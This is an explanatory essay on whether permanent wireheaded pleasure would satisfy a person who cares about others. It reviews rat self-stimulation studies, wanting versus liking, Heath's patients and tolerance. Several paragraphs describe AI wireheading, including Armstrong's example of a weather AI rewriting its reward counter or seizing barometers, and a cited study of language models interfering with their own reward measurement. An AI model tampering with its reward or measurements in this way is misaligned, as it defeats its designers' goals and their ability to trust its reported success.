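# Wireheading in humans: would permanent pleasure satisfy people who care about others and the world?

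## What wireheading is and what the question asks

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, for instance with an electrode in the brain, instead of through the events in the world that normally cause it. The idea comes from rat experiments in the 1950s and the name from science fiction. Philosophers use the idea to test theories of what makes a life go well, and AI researchers use the same word for a machine that tampers with its own measure of success.

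Suppose Judith has a nine-year-old son and works for a campaign to replace lead water pipes. A surgeon offers her an implant that will give her the most intense pleasure a human brain can produce, for the rest of her life. The pleasure will not fade, and she will not come out of this permanent pleasure state. Nurses will feed her and keep her clean. Her son will grow up with relatives, and the campaign will go on without her. Judith fully believes that the implant works. Would the permanent pleasure state satisfy her?

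It is easy to answer no, because Judith wants her son to do well and the pipes to come out of the ground, and the implant does nothing for either. But yes is just as easy to defend, since she will feel no lack of anything once the current is on. People who argue about cases like hers often cite the rat experiments, so it helps to know what happened in them before weighing the two answers.

### The 1954 experiments

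In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist who had just finished his doctorate, and Peter Milner, a graduate student, were working under Donald Hebb at McGill University in Montreal. They meant to stimulate the reticular formation, a brainstem network that helps control arousal. Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward*, a review of the field, that Milner and a fellow student had theorized that activity there strengthens whatever the animal has just done, but their rats tended to avoid the places where the current came on. Then Olds, who had little surgical practice, implanted an electrode himself and missed the target by a long way. In *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Norgren (2015), who had studied in Olds's laboratory, attributes the discovery that followed to "a happy convergence of ineptitude and insight".

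The stray electrode had landed in the rat's forebrain. Olds described what happened in *Scientific American* in 1956, in a passage that HedWeb's *James Olds* reprints. Whenever the rat walked into one corner of a large box, it got a brief shock to the brain, and it kept returning to that corner. After several returns it wandered off and fell asleep, but the next day it seemed even keener. By rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock, the experimenters could lead the rat to a different corner within five minutes. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. They gave it a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to run to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

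For their published study, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), Olds and Milner moved to a Skinner box, a small cage with a lever, so that the rats could deliver the current to themselves. *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary on the science-writing site NeuWrite West, describes the procedure. For three hours, every press of the lever sent current through the electrode; for the next thirty minutes, the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner divided the time into 30-second intervals, counted those in which the rat pressed at least once, and compared the two periods. They classed a site as rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on and punishing if it pressed less; at many sites the current made no difference. When the electrode was in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus, they judged the reward's control over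 the animal extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

Olds (1958) gave fuller numbers four years later in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, and a rat had to let go and press again to get more. Without current, a rat pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay under the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With rewarding current, rats pressed 200 or more times in the first hour, and up to 7,000 times an hour at the most sensitive sites. Rewarding sites were not rare. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes spread through the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made the rats come back for more, 11 made them keep away, and 29 did neither.

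Most psychologists of the day thought that reward was relief from a drive such as hunger or pain, and that animals learned whatever reduced the drive. Rats that worked to add excitation to their own brains did not fit this theory. Colleagues proposed other explanations, which Olds lists in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, a later article for general readers. Perhaps the current merely agitated the rats, and a large animal in a small box kept hitting the big pedal by accident. Or perhaps each shock left something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. So Olds had rats run a maze for the current and timed the first run of each day, when any itch from the day before should have gone. The average time fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50 on the second, then 30, then 12, because the rats remembered where the current was and ran to get it.

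Rats would also endure pain for brain stimulation. In another test, a rat could press one lever three times, then had to cross a grid that shocked its feet to press a second lever three more times. The shock increased until the rat gave up. Well-fed rats crossing for brain stimulation tolerated far stronger shocks than rats crossing for food after 24 hours without eating.

This shows that the current is a reward in the behavioural sense, meaning that animals learn and repeat whatever produces it. Researchers inferred that it also gives pleasure partly because of how they used words at the time. Norgren notes that psychologists then treated reinforcement as the same thing as reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. Shizgal doubts this inference because an animal may repeat an act without enjoying it, and researchers still dispute how to interpret the reports of human patients with electrodes.

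### The claim that the rats starved

Some tell a grimmer version of the story, in which the rats press the lever until they die. Yampolskiy writes in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), a survey of wireheading in machines, that Olds and Milner's rats lost "all interest in sex, sleep, food and water" and died prematurely.

The 1954 study cannot have shown this. Its rats spent only a few hours in the box on two consecutive days, too short a time to starve. The rats also slept. The first rat dozed off in the middle of its first day, and in the Skinner box a rat whose current had stopped would press about seven times and go to sleep. The first rat died before the tests were over, but Norgren gives no cause, and mentions the death because it left Olds and Milner unable to find the electrode's position under a microscope.

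Later experiments used longer sessions, and the results depended on where the electrode was. In 1958, Olds reported that a rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down. One with an electrode in the septal area, the region named in the title of the 1954 paper, pressed 1,000 times a day when it had one hour of access, and still only 1,000 times when it had 24. Olds interpreted this as genuine satiation. At one rewarding site in the forebrain, the current made a rat eat almost 50 percent more than usual, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of all interest in food.

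The starvation result comes from Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. According to Shizgal's summary, their rats could get food only in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and they worked for the stimulation and starved. Olds's later article describes a similar experiment, in which rats had 45 minutes a day at a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed to stay healthy. When they were also given a pedal for brain stimulation, they almost stopped eating and would have died if the experimenter had not intervened.

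With no such time limit, a rat can apparently keep pressing for weeks. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, left one rat with the current available around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the test. A rat cannot live 20 days without water, so this one must have been drinking, and presumably eating, between presses.

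So the popular claim attributes a real finding to the wrong experiment. If a rat with a suitably placed electrode has only 45 minutes a day in which to eat or stimulate its brain, it may choose the stimulation and waste away. That is alarming, but the experiment forces a choice between stimulation and food, which the rat wants for itself. Judith hesitates because of her son and other people's water, and the experiment doesn't test concern for others.

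### How the word came about and widened

The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's fiction. In his Known Space stories, according to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, a wirehead is a person with a brain implant, the "droud", that stimulates the pleasure centres. Wireheading is the most addictive habit known in the stories. Only one character recovers from it, and most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Such a death is central to "Death by Ecstasy", which first appeared in 1969 as *The Organleggers*. The doomed rats of the popular story resemble Niven's wireheads more than Olds's animals, and perhaps the fiction has influenced how people tell that story.

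The term was later extended to cases that don't involve a wire. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, an entry in the wiki of the rationalist forum LessWrong, starts with electrical stimulation of the brain, then extends the term to any method that yields "counterfeit utility" by maximising a good feeling while it "fails to realize what we value". Yampolskiy applies the term even more broadly, to examples such as drugs, forged banknotes, students who bribe a teacher for a grade, companies that pay for good reviews, and sex with contraception. In his view, people in all these cases go straight for the reward and skip the productive behaviour that it normally accompanies.

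The broad sense is awkward because whether a pleasure is counterfeit depends on whose values set the standard. In the contraception example, sexual pleasure may have evolved because it led to children, but a couple who do not want a child lose nothing they value by using a condom. The GreaterWrong definition also settles in advance whether wireheading would satisfy Judith, because it defines wireheading as failing to realise what people value. The plain sense, pleasure or reward without its usual causes, leaves that question open.

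AI researchers needed a definition of wireheading that doesn't refer to feelings. Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, a number they receive after acting, which training uses to adjust their behaviour. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* describes an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI that controls the weather is rewarded for raising air pressure. The AI is wireheading if it rewrites its own reward counter, seizes every barometer in the world and sets them all to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Armstrong is less sure that the word applies if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure, although something has plainly gone wrong. In the clear cases, the AI takes control of the measuring system without changing what the system was meant to measure.

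Some neuroscientists describe the rat in similar terms. On one theory that Shizgal reviews, the brain predicts how much reward is coming, then uses the difference between the prediction and the actual reward to revise both the prediction and the behaviour. A burst of firing in certain midbrain neurons, which release dopamine, signals this difference. The electrode triggers the burst even though nothing good has happened, so the rat comes to value pressing the lever more and more, and is "the victim of a hallucination of value". The original theory has trouble explaining why well-practised rats keep choosing a stronger current over a weaker one. If every burst raised the lever's value further, that value should eventually reach its maximum with either current.

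A reward signal differs from a utility function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent values them. Yampolskiy uses the terms interchangeably, but that would be a mistake in Judith's case. Her utility function would give a high score to a future in which her son is well, even if she never hears about it. She could receive a reward signal whether or not he is well.

### Two senses of "satisfy"

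There is the same gap in the ordinary word "satisfy". Suppose a man posts a birthday present to his sister abroad and goes to bed pleased because the tracking page shows "delivered", but the courier left the parcel at the wrong house. The man has felt satisfaction, the feeling that one's wants are met, but his sister does not have the present he wanted her to have. Now suppose the page shows "lost" while his sister is unwrapping the parcel. He is miserable, even though he has exactly what he wanted. Philosophers call this fulfilment, which means that what a person wants is actually the case, whether or not the person feels it.

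Judith's quick yes was about felt satisfaction, and her quick no was about fulfilment. The two differ most for other-regarding values, which concern other people or the world rather than one's own experience. Her hopes for her son are other-regarding, while her wish for a hot bath is mostly about her own experience.

Whether the implant would be good for Judith is a separate question from whether it would give her what she wants. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, which implies that few lives would be better for her than one of permanent pleasure. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experience she likes while cutting her off from the world, is a well-known attempt to refute this view. But Judith can accept hedonism and still ask whether the implant would give her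 what she wants, because people often want things that don't benefit them, for the sake of someone else.

Her case therefore raises three questions. The first is whether permanent pleasure would fulfil her values concerning other people, or only make her feel as if it had. The second is whether she would still hold those values after a month of stimulation, or after ten years. If she would not, the third is whether to judge the offer by the values she holds when she signs the consent form or by whatever values she has left after the implant.

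## What electrodes and drugs produce: wanting, liking and tolerance

The electrodes and drugs that people cite as precedents for Judith's implant fall well short of what the surgeon promises her. Researchers disagree about whether the best-known electrodes gave much pleasure, because an animal or a person can work hard for something without enjoying it.

### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, believed it too, until some experiments on taste contradicted it. Robinson and Berridge (2024) describe this in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, a review of their own theory and its critics.

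The experiments relied on facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and so do apes, monkeys and rats. A rat doesn't have to learn this reaction or work for the taste, so researchers can use its expression to measure enjoyment separately from how hard it will try to get more.

Rats given a drug that blocks dopamine receptors licked their lips at sugar as much as ever, which is evidence that dopamine does not produce the pleasure. The experimenters then injected a toxin that destroyed dopamine connections in the brain's reward pathways. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine there never ate or drank of their own accord and pursued no other reward, but they still licked their lips like healthy rats when someone ran a sweet solution into their mouths. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and they gaped at it once they had.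 When the experimenters stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats went after food more eagerly and ate more of it, but their faces showed no extra enjoyment.

Robinson and Berridge concluded that reward involves two partly separate processes. Wanting, the drive to pursue something, depends on dopamine, while liking, the enjoyment of it, does not. Consistent with this, people whose dopamine is suppressed say they want a reward less but like it as much as before. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they lack the motivation to pursue them.

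Wanting can even operate without the person noticing. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion into a vein. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to affect the heart. The users said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users did much the same for a tiny dose of morphine.

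Liking seems to depend on much less brain tissue than wanting. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the circuitry of liking as small, chemically restricted and fragile, and suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer in life than intense desires. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, call the sites that generate it "hedonic hot spots". In a rat, each is about a cubic millimetre. One is in the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain that also receives dopamine, and takes up only about a tenth of that structure. A tiny injection of an opioid drug into this spot doubles the rat's lip-licking at sugar. Dopamine stimulation in the same spot makes the rat want to eat more but leaves the licking unchanged. An opioid injection too far back can halve the licking. There is a second hot spot in the neighbouring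 ventral pallidum, and if experimenters block the opioid signal at either one, stimulating the other no longer raises liking.

A rat's facial reaction might occur without any conscious feeling. Robinson and Berridge generally put "liking" in quotation marks when they mean the reaction rather than the feeling. The human ratings give some evidence about the feeling, since a person can report that a milkshake tastes good.

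*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) disputes that wanting and liking separate so easily. It argues that wanting normally works by changing how rewarding something is, and that the exceptions mostly involve artificial interference with dopamine, including in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine. That may well be right about everyday life, but Judith's implant would also be artificial interference, so her case could be one of the exceptions.

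### Robert Heath's patients

Human evidence about pleasure electrodes comes largely from Robert Heath of Tulane University in New Orleans, who first put electrodes deep in a mental patient's brain in 1950. Hooper and Teresi interviewed Heath for a popular book excerpted in *The Orgasmic Brain* (1986), which reports that he had operated on 26 patients by 1952. Some had epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or untreatable pain, but most came from the back wards of state mental hospitals.

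Heath aimed many of his electrodes at what he called the septal region. He used the name loosely, so his targets may have differed from the one in the 1954 rats. According to *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, a case report on an epilepsy patient, his septal region included several structures, among them part of the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. His electrodes could therefore have reached tissue involved in wanting as well as tissue involved in liking. According to the same report, in 1964 Heath described varying degrees of sexual arousal, but never an orgasm, in 54 patients during electrical stimulation, and researchers disagree about whether the current gave pleasure or only a craving for more of it.

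Some patients seem to have felt good. Hooper and Teresi watched a film from 1969 in which a woman with a blank face talks in a tired monotone. A technician in another room, whom she can't hear, switches on the current. She smiles, giggles, asks Heath what he is doing, and says, "You must be hitting some goody place." She had no cue that the current was on, so it is unlikely that she was reacting to please the doctor. But she was very ill, and the film shows a lift in mood far short of maximal pleasure. Delgado's *Physical Control of the Mind* describes 23 patients with schizophrenia who became more alert during septal stimulation, but only sometimes also became talkative, euphoric or pleased.

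The best-known patient is a man called B-19 in Heath's 1972 report. He was gay and had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Like some of the others, he wore a device on his belt with three or four buttons, each wired to a different part of his brain, and the device counted his presses. Hooper and Teresi, who tell his story without using the code, say that he stimulated his septal region about 1,500 times an hour, a figure Heath gave them in conversation years later. B-19 reported feeling pleasure, alertness and warmth. He protested each time the staff took the device away, and pleaded to press the button just a few more times.

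A man who pleads for the button wants the current but may not enjoy it, though such cases are usually told as stories of overwhelming pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach reopened the dispute over pleasure electrodes in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure* (2008), and their 2015 review concluded that the classic electrodes may not have generated pleasure after all. B-19 did put pleasure on his list, which is some evidence that he felt it, but his button-pressing adds very little. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), a study of two patients, found that people will stimulate some sites at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. It is therefore hard to infer much from the press counts in other cases, such as that of a man with narcolepsy whose stimulator, Delgado writes, recorded his presses at several sites for seventeen weeks.

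Heath later played down the comparison with rats. When Hooper and Teresi asked whether people were as compulsive, he said no: "People don't self-stimulate constantly -- as long as they're feeling good." In his experience, the current had a big effect on people only when they were depressed, and their memories and surroundings also mattered. In the student essay *Wireheading: Towards a Consumer Market?* (2012), Jessica Taylor infers from this that people who aren't depressed would not stimulate themselves compulsively.

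Heath's single remark is weak evidence. His patients were ill, so he was comparing their good days with their bad ones, and he gave no figures. Taylor calls the man who pressed 1,500 times an hour depressed, which would fit the remark, but Hooper and Teresi don't. Taylor also mentions a woman who became addicted to a thalamic electrode implanted for pain. If Heath was right, the surgeon's current might do very little for Judith, because she isn't depressed.

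This work has a bad ethical record. According to Heath, B-19 wanted to change his sexual orientation, so Heath had him watch stag films while pressing the septal button. After clearing it with the state attorney general, the doctors paid a woman fifty dollars to have sex with him in a blacked-out room while they recorded his brain waves from next door. Heath called it "a very successful experience", but Hooper and Teresi add that the conversion was only temporary. A psychiatric patient wired to his doctors' equipment probably could not have freely agreed to any of this.

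Colleagues had objected to Heath's work long before. In 1952 he showed a film in which current to a restrained man's midbrain made him grimace and threaten to kill a doctor. Some in the audience were outraged, but Heath maintained that they had misread the film because the current caused rage, not pain, which is a weak defence. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, an ethics paper on modern brain stimulation, uses a 1963 experiment by Heath's group as its clear example of mind control. The group had implanted electrodes in eight structures of a 35-year-old man's brain and given him a lever and a button. They then kept changing which electrode each control activated and the strength of the current, much as others had done with rats and monkeys.

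Heath believed that the primary symptom of schizophrenia was a defect in the pleasure response, and that stimulation could treat it. His patients depended on him and must often have known what he hoped to hear, which also weakens the evidence.

### Craving without enjoyment

Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Are wireheads happy?* (2010) applies the distinction between wanting and liking to wireheading. People and animals with the electrode get upset when it is removed and will do anything to get it back. This makes them look happy, but they would behave the same way if the current made them want more of it without giving them any enjoyment. A person could pay a black-market surgeon for the operation and end up no happier, but "really really want to keep the wirehead circuit running."

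Alexander thinks everyone has had milder versions of this gap between wanting and liking. After one Pringle he badly wants a second, though he wouldn't name Pringles among his favourite foods and the first one didn't change his opinion of them. The reverse happened when he tried to write a novel. He loved every minute of writing it but never got past the second chapter, because he couldn't make himself sit down and write.

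The argument works only if the electrode drives wanting much more than liking. Studies in rats give good evidence that dopamine does this. The evidence is much weaker for a particular human electrode, because nobody can say exactly which cells Heath's current reached, and at least some of his patients reported feeling good. So the argument establishes that a wirehead might crave the current without enjoying it, but not that B-19 did.

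An externalist theory of pleasure would block the argument. On this theory, pleasures share no special feeling, and an experience is pleasant if the person has a favourable attitude to it, such as wanting it to continue. B-19's pleading would then be good evidence of pleasure, since wanting the experience to continue would be part of what made it pleasant. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, reject the theory because it reverses an ordinary explanation, in which people say they want an experience to continue because it is pleasant. The cocaine users are also a difficulty for the theory, because they worked for an infusion they could not feel and so had no experience to take a favourable attitude towards.

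The natural reply to Alexander is that moving the electrode, or using a better device, might produce pleasure. According to the wiki entry on GreaterWrong, most forms of wireheading now under discussion might only motivate a person to continue, but there is no reason why another form could not produce real pleasure. Such a device might act on the hotspots. Like the opioid injections, using light to switch on neurons in the ventral pallidum hotspot doubled rats' lip-licking at sugar.

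In those tests, though, the treatment made sugar more enjoyable, whereas Judith's implant would have to create enjoyment on its own. Rats do come to prefer a place where they have received an opioid injection into the accumbens hotspot, even without sugar, but that preference may reflect wanting rather than liking. Alexander quotes a claim that opioid stimulation of the ventral pallidum produces "emotionally self-sufficient bliss", which goes well beyond the evidence from rats' tongue movements.

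An ordinary electrode may also be too imprecise to produce liking. *Deep Brain Stimulation in the Nucleus Accumbens for Binge Eating Disorder*, a study in rats, found that the results depended heavily on the frequency, current and exact site of stimulation. It also discusses the possibility that stimulating one part of the accumbens makes the hotspots less active, which would reduce liking.

Still, the reply only requires such a device to be possible, and there is some reason to think it is. Crisp and Kringelbach review evidence that the pleasures of food, sex, drugs, music and friends activate overlapping brain networks. They favour what they call the bolt-on view, on which an experience becomes pleasant when activity in a shared pleasure circuit is added to it. If they are right, a device that stimulated this circuit directly could give Judith the same pleasure she gets from seeing her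 son, without her seeing him. They admit that much of the evidence has yet to be gathered.

### How drugs lose their effect

A device that does produce pleasure might still stop working, as many drugs do. A user develops tolerance when the same dose has less and less effect, and goes through withdrawal when the drug wears off or the supply ends.

Robinson and Berridge describe the standard explanation, opponent-process theory, but argue that it leaves out something important. In this theory, the first dose triggers a pleasant response, and the brain answers with an opposing, unpleasant one that brings mood back towards its usual level. The opposing response is weak at first but grows stronger and lasts longer with repeated doses, while the pleasant response stays the same size. The user therefore feels less pleasure while the drug is in the body, which is tolerance. When the drug wears off,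 the opposing response continues, and the user feels worse than before the first dose. Another dose relieves this withdrawal.

Individual cells also adapt. Neurons that receive too much dopamine, for example, can reduce the number of one type of dopamine receptor, so the same amount of dopamine has less effect.

On this theory, addicts take drugs mainly to escape distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many do, but think this can't be the main problem. One study followed cocaine users for 28 days after they stopped and found only modest, fairly short-lived withdrawal symptoms. People also relapse months or years after withdrawal has passed. Robinson and Berridge attribute this to sensitization, the opposite of tolerance. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it, and the change can last for years.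 Wanting grows while liking stays the same or declines. Not everyone is vulnerable, and only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted.

Sensitization and tolerance can develop in the same animal. Rats that take cocaine for six or more hours a day may show no sensitization when the supply stops, but it appears when experimenters test them again after 30 days. Sensitization is strongest in rats that binge, pause and binge again, a pattern closer to how people use drugs.

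Tolerance is probably the bigger of the two threats to the surgeon's promise, because Judith's implant would never pause. It particularly threatens the better-placed device, because the hotspots respond to opioids, and opioid drugs produce strong tolerance and withdrawal. The 2026 paper *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* examines how well the wanting theory fits these drugs, which is still an open question.

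### Whether stimulation wears off

Advocates of wireheading often say that electrical stimulation does not cause tolerance. Taylor writes that "no tolerance has been observed resulting from wireheading", but gives no source.

The rat experiments seem to support her, especially the rat that was still pressing after 20 days. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, reports that other rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. *Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review written 25 years after the first experiments, calls self-stimulation robust and says that animals sometimes continue to the point of exhaustion.

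But pressing measures how much a rat wants the current, not how much it enjoys it. A rat that stopped enjoying the current on the second day might press just as fast on the twentieth, as an addict may pursue a drug he no longer enjoys much. The rats also took the current in short pulses at moments they chose, while Judith would get hers continuously. Even the pressing didn't always last. Olds's rat with a septal electrode pressed no more in 24 hours than in one.

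Heath's later patients provide better evidence of a lasting effect. From 1976 he implanted "pacemakers" that stimulated the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, for five minutes in every ten. His first patient, a violent young man, calmed down and went home, but later tried to murder his parents and badly wounded a neighbour. X-rays showed that the wires from the battery had broken, and his rages subsided after Heath's team reconnected them. Another patient, a former physicist, stopped hearing voices that told him to strangle his wife. He too relapsed when his wires broke and recovered after the repair. The effect apparently hadn't worn off in these two men, since it stopped when the current was cut off and returned when the current was restored.

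These are Heath's own accounts of his successes, and by his estimate only about half of some seventy patients improved substantially. The treatment was also intermittent, and Hooper and Teresi report rage, voices and gloom but give no measure of how much pleasure anyone felt from month to month. Testing Taylor's claim would require keeping the current constant for a long time and tracking liking, by asking people how good it feels or by watching rats' faces. None of the evidence here does that, so her claim may be true but is unproven.

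A more careful defence is that stimulation may cause tolerance, but the tolerance is avoidable. *Against the Inevitability of Habituation to Continuous Bliss* (2025), a short LessWrong post by a user called CanYouFeelTheBenefits, points out that pleasures fade because of specific changes in cells. Receptors become fewer, signalling inside the cell adapts, and synapses, the junctions between neurons, become less responsive. If engineers could prevent or redesign these processes, the pleasure would not have to fade.

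This is a good answer to people who say that endless bliss is impossible. They are generalising from brains as they are now, in which nice smells and favourite foods do lose their appeal. Humans also get used to good fortune and eventually become indifferent to what once brought them joy. *Take in Your Hen* (Gregory, 2026) defends this tendency against the charge that it makes people's happiness unfitting, but whether people ought to adapt is separate from whether they must. Taylor adds that people differ in their usual level of happiness, partly for genetic reasons, so a brain can evidently stay happier than average. But the happiest people alive are nowhere near the state that the surgeon is offering, and the 2025 post doesn't explain how anyone would switch off the adaptation, or what else would go wrong if they did.

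### What permanent pleasure has to mean

The arguments about Judith's values therefore apply only to an implant much better than any that exists. It has to produce liking that she feels. If it only made her crave the current, or if the pleasure wore off by the spring, she could refuse it for reasons unrelated to her son, and a hedonist would also advise her to refuse it. The implant has to work on someone who is already reasonably content, without a sweet taste or a piece of good news to amplify. Her brain must also not adapt to the stimulation, either because engineers have blocked the adaptation or because this kind of stimulation turns out not to cause any.

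It is fair to assume that the surgeon can produce real, lasting pleasure. Fake or short-lived pleasure might fail to satisfy people for that reason alone, which would not tell us whether permanent pleasure would satisfy a person who cares about others.

Even if we grant this, we don't know what would happen to Judith's wanting. The rats without dopamine still enjoyed sugar when someone put it in their mouths, but they would not cross the cage to get it. An implant could in principle leave Judith like that, full of pleasure but with no motivation to pursue anything. It could also leave her motivation unchanged, so that she felt wonderful and still wanted to get up and take care of her son.

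## Why wireheading a person with many values is more than constant pleasure

Even a perfect implant would act on only one of the things Judith cares about, her own pleasure, and would leave her son and the water pipes to other people. A defender of wireheading can answer that a surgeon who can produce any feeling could also make her feel that her son is thriving, or stop her caring whether he is. But those are different operations from the one on offer, and each would change something different about her.

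### Pleasure among other values

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who expected pills that simulate the joy of scientific discovery to replace the real thing. When Yudkowsky told him afterwards that he wouldn't take them, Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

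He argues that happiness accompanies most of what people do but isn't their only reason for doing it. A blogger who takes ibuprofen for a headache is glad to lose the pain, but may have taken it mainly to finish a post. To show that people value only happiness, one would have to show that no other consequence ever counts in their decisions, which is a lot to prove. But one man's refusal of an imaginary pill doesn't prove that people value other things, since people can misjudge their own motives.

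In a larger study, *What Do People Want?*, the economists Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked 896 American online workers about 126 aspects of life. The respondents rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between pairs of small changes, of one to eight points each, such as a rise in their family's happiness or a rise in how much others honour their traditions. The economists used 574,282 of these choices to estimate how much people valued one more point of each aspect.

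Parents valued a one-point gain in "your children's health" about 67 times as much as a one-point gain in the average aspect. Other aspects related to family, money and health were typically worth 5 to 20 times the average, while happiness and life satisfaction were worth only about 1.6 to 2 times. At face value, these ratios mean a typical parent would give up more than 30 points of happiness for one point of a child's health, although the respondents never faced a swap that large.

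Concern for people outside the family scored much lower. "You feeling generous" ranked 107th of the 126 items, and a group of items about social justice scored about a quarter of the average. So these respondents would probably understand Judith's worry about her son much better than her worry about other people's pipes.

Parents may say that their children come first because anything else would sound bad. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this by having people rate how bad it would look to want each aspect openly. The ratings explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them barely changed the ranking. It is harder to separate a child's health from the parent's happiness, because a sick child makes a parent miserable. The method assumes that respondents imagined the child's health changing while their own happiness stayed the same, and some of them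 probably didn't.

In an earlier working paper, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would give them more well-being. The two answers usually matched, but in some cases people systematically chose the option they expected to give them less well-being. Family happiness and a sense of purpose helped explain the choices even after the economists accounted for predicted well-being.

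Pleasure still matters. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of about 4,600 Americans, who put a high value on happiness, alongside family, health, security and freedom. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) argues that people do not desire pleasure alone, because wanting and liking are separate. This is weaker evidence than the survey that people value other things, because a person can crave something without valuing it.

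### Definitions for someone with many values

The introductory site AISafety.info describes wireheading as reaching into an agent's head and raising a counter that shows how satisfied it is. This description works well for a simple agent, but it is unclear what the counter would be for Judith, because a surgeon could turn up her pleasure, her sense that her son is well, or her sense that she has nothing left to do.

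A more exact definition compares an agent's true utility, which depends on how things really are, with its substitute utility, an estimate it makes from its own picture of the world. People need such estimates because they can't inspect everything they care about. Judith can't follow her son around at school, so she judges how he is doing by his mood at supper. An agent counts as wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between the two, and it wireheads itself if it deliberately creates or seeks out such gaps. A mother who stops opening letters from the school because they upset her is doing this in a small way.

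Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, objects that this definition is too general because it covers almost every case of pursuing a stand-in for the real goal. He would restrict the word to agents that take over a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, as his weather AI does with the barometers. A school that drills its pupils for an exam usually isn't wireheading, because drilling is still a kind of teaching. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between an AI exploiting a badly chosen reward and interfering with how the reward is measured.

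In Judith's case the narrow channel would be her feelings about how her life is going, which are a very small part of the world compared with her son's childhood. Armstrong's definition is the more useful of the two for deciding which cases count as wireheading. But both definitions depend on what the agent values, so the same implant could wirehead Judith but not a neighbour who wants only pleasure, since it gives him exactly what he wants. Armstrong accepts this and says that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder".

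A person's true utility is also hard to identify. With an AI, one can at least ask what its designers intended. An AI that overwrites its own reward may be doing just what its program specifies, and people call it wireheaded because its designers meant something else. Nobody designed Judith to a specification, and her values conflict. If she accepts the implant, she satisfies her desire for pleasure at the expense of her other desires. Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that even among AI systems, only those that learn from a reward signal have an exact counterpart to the rat's electrode.

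### Four different operations

The surgeon has offered Judith direct stimulation of her brain's pleasure system. It would leave her senses and memory alone, so she would still know that her son had gone to live with relatives. If he was unhappy there, she could know that too and still feel marvellous. Her wishes for him and for the pipes would go unfulfilled unless other people fulfilled them. She might even want the stimulation to stop. Sotala (2010) points out in *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* that someone could enjoy every minute on a device and still want it to end.

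A simulated experience would change what reaches her senses. She would see her son across the breakfast table and watch workmen lift the last lead pipe out of the ground. She would believe all of it, and her pleasure system would respond as it does to real events. The device has to go through the senses because people can't just decide what to believe. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on why animals and AIs might avoid wireheading, gives the example of an animal running from a predator, which can't tell itself that it is relaxing on a beach. Someone who wants a new belief has to get it indirectly, perhaps by joining a cult and expecting its members to persuade them.

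The simulation would do no more than direct stimulation to fulfil Judith's wishes for the real boy and the real pipes. It would also frustrate any wish she has to know the truth or to spend time with real people. Yudkowsky says that he wouldn't enter such a simulation even if he could take a pill to forget that he had done so. If her son and friends joined her in a shared simulation, Judith would have their real company at a simulated breakfast, but the real pipes would still be in the ground.

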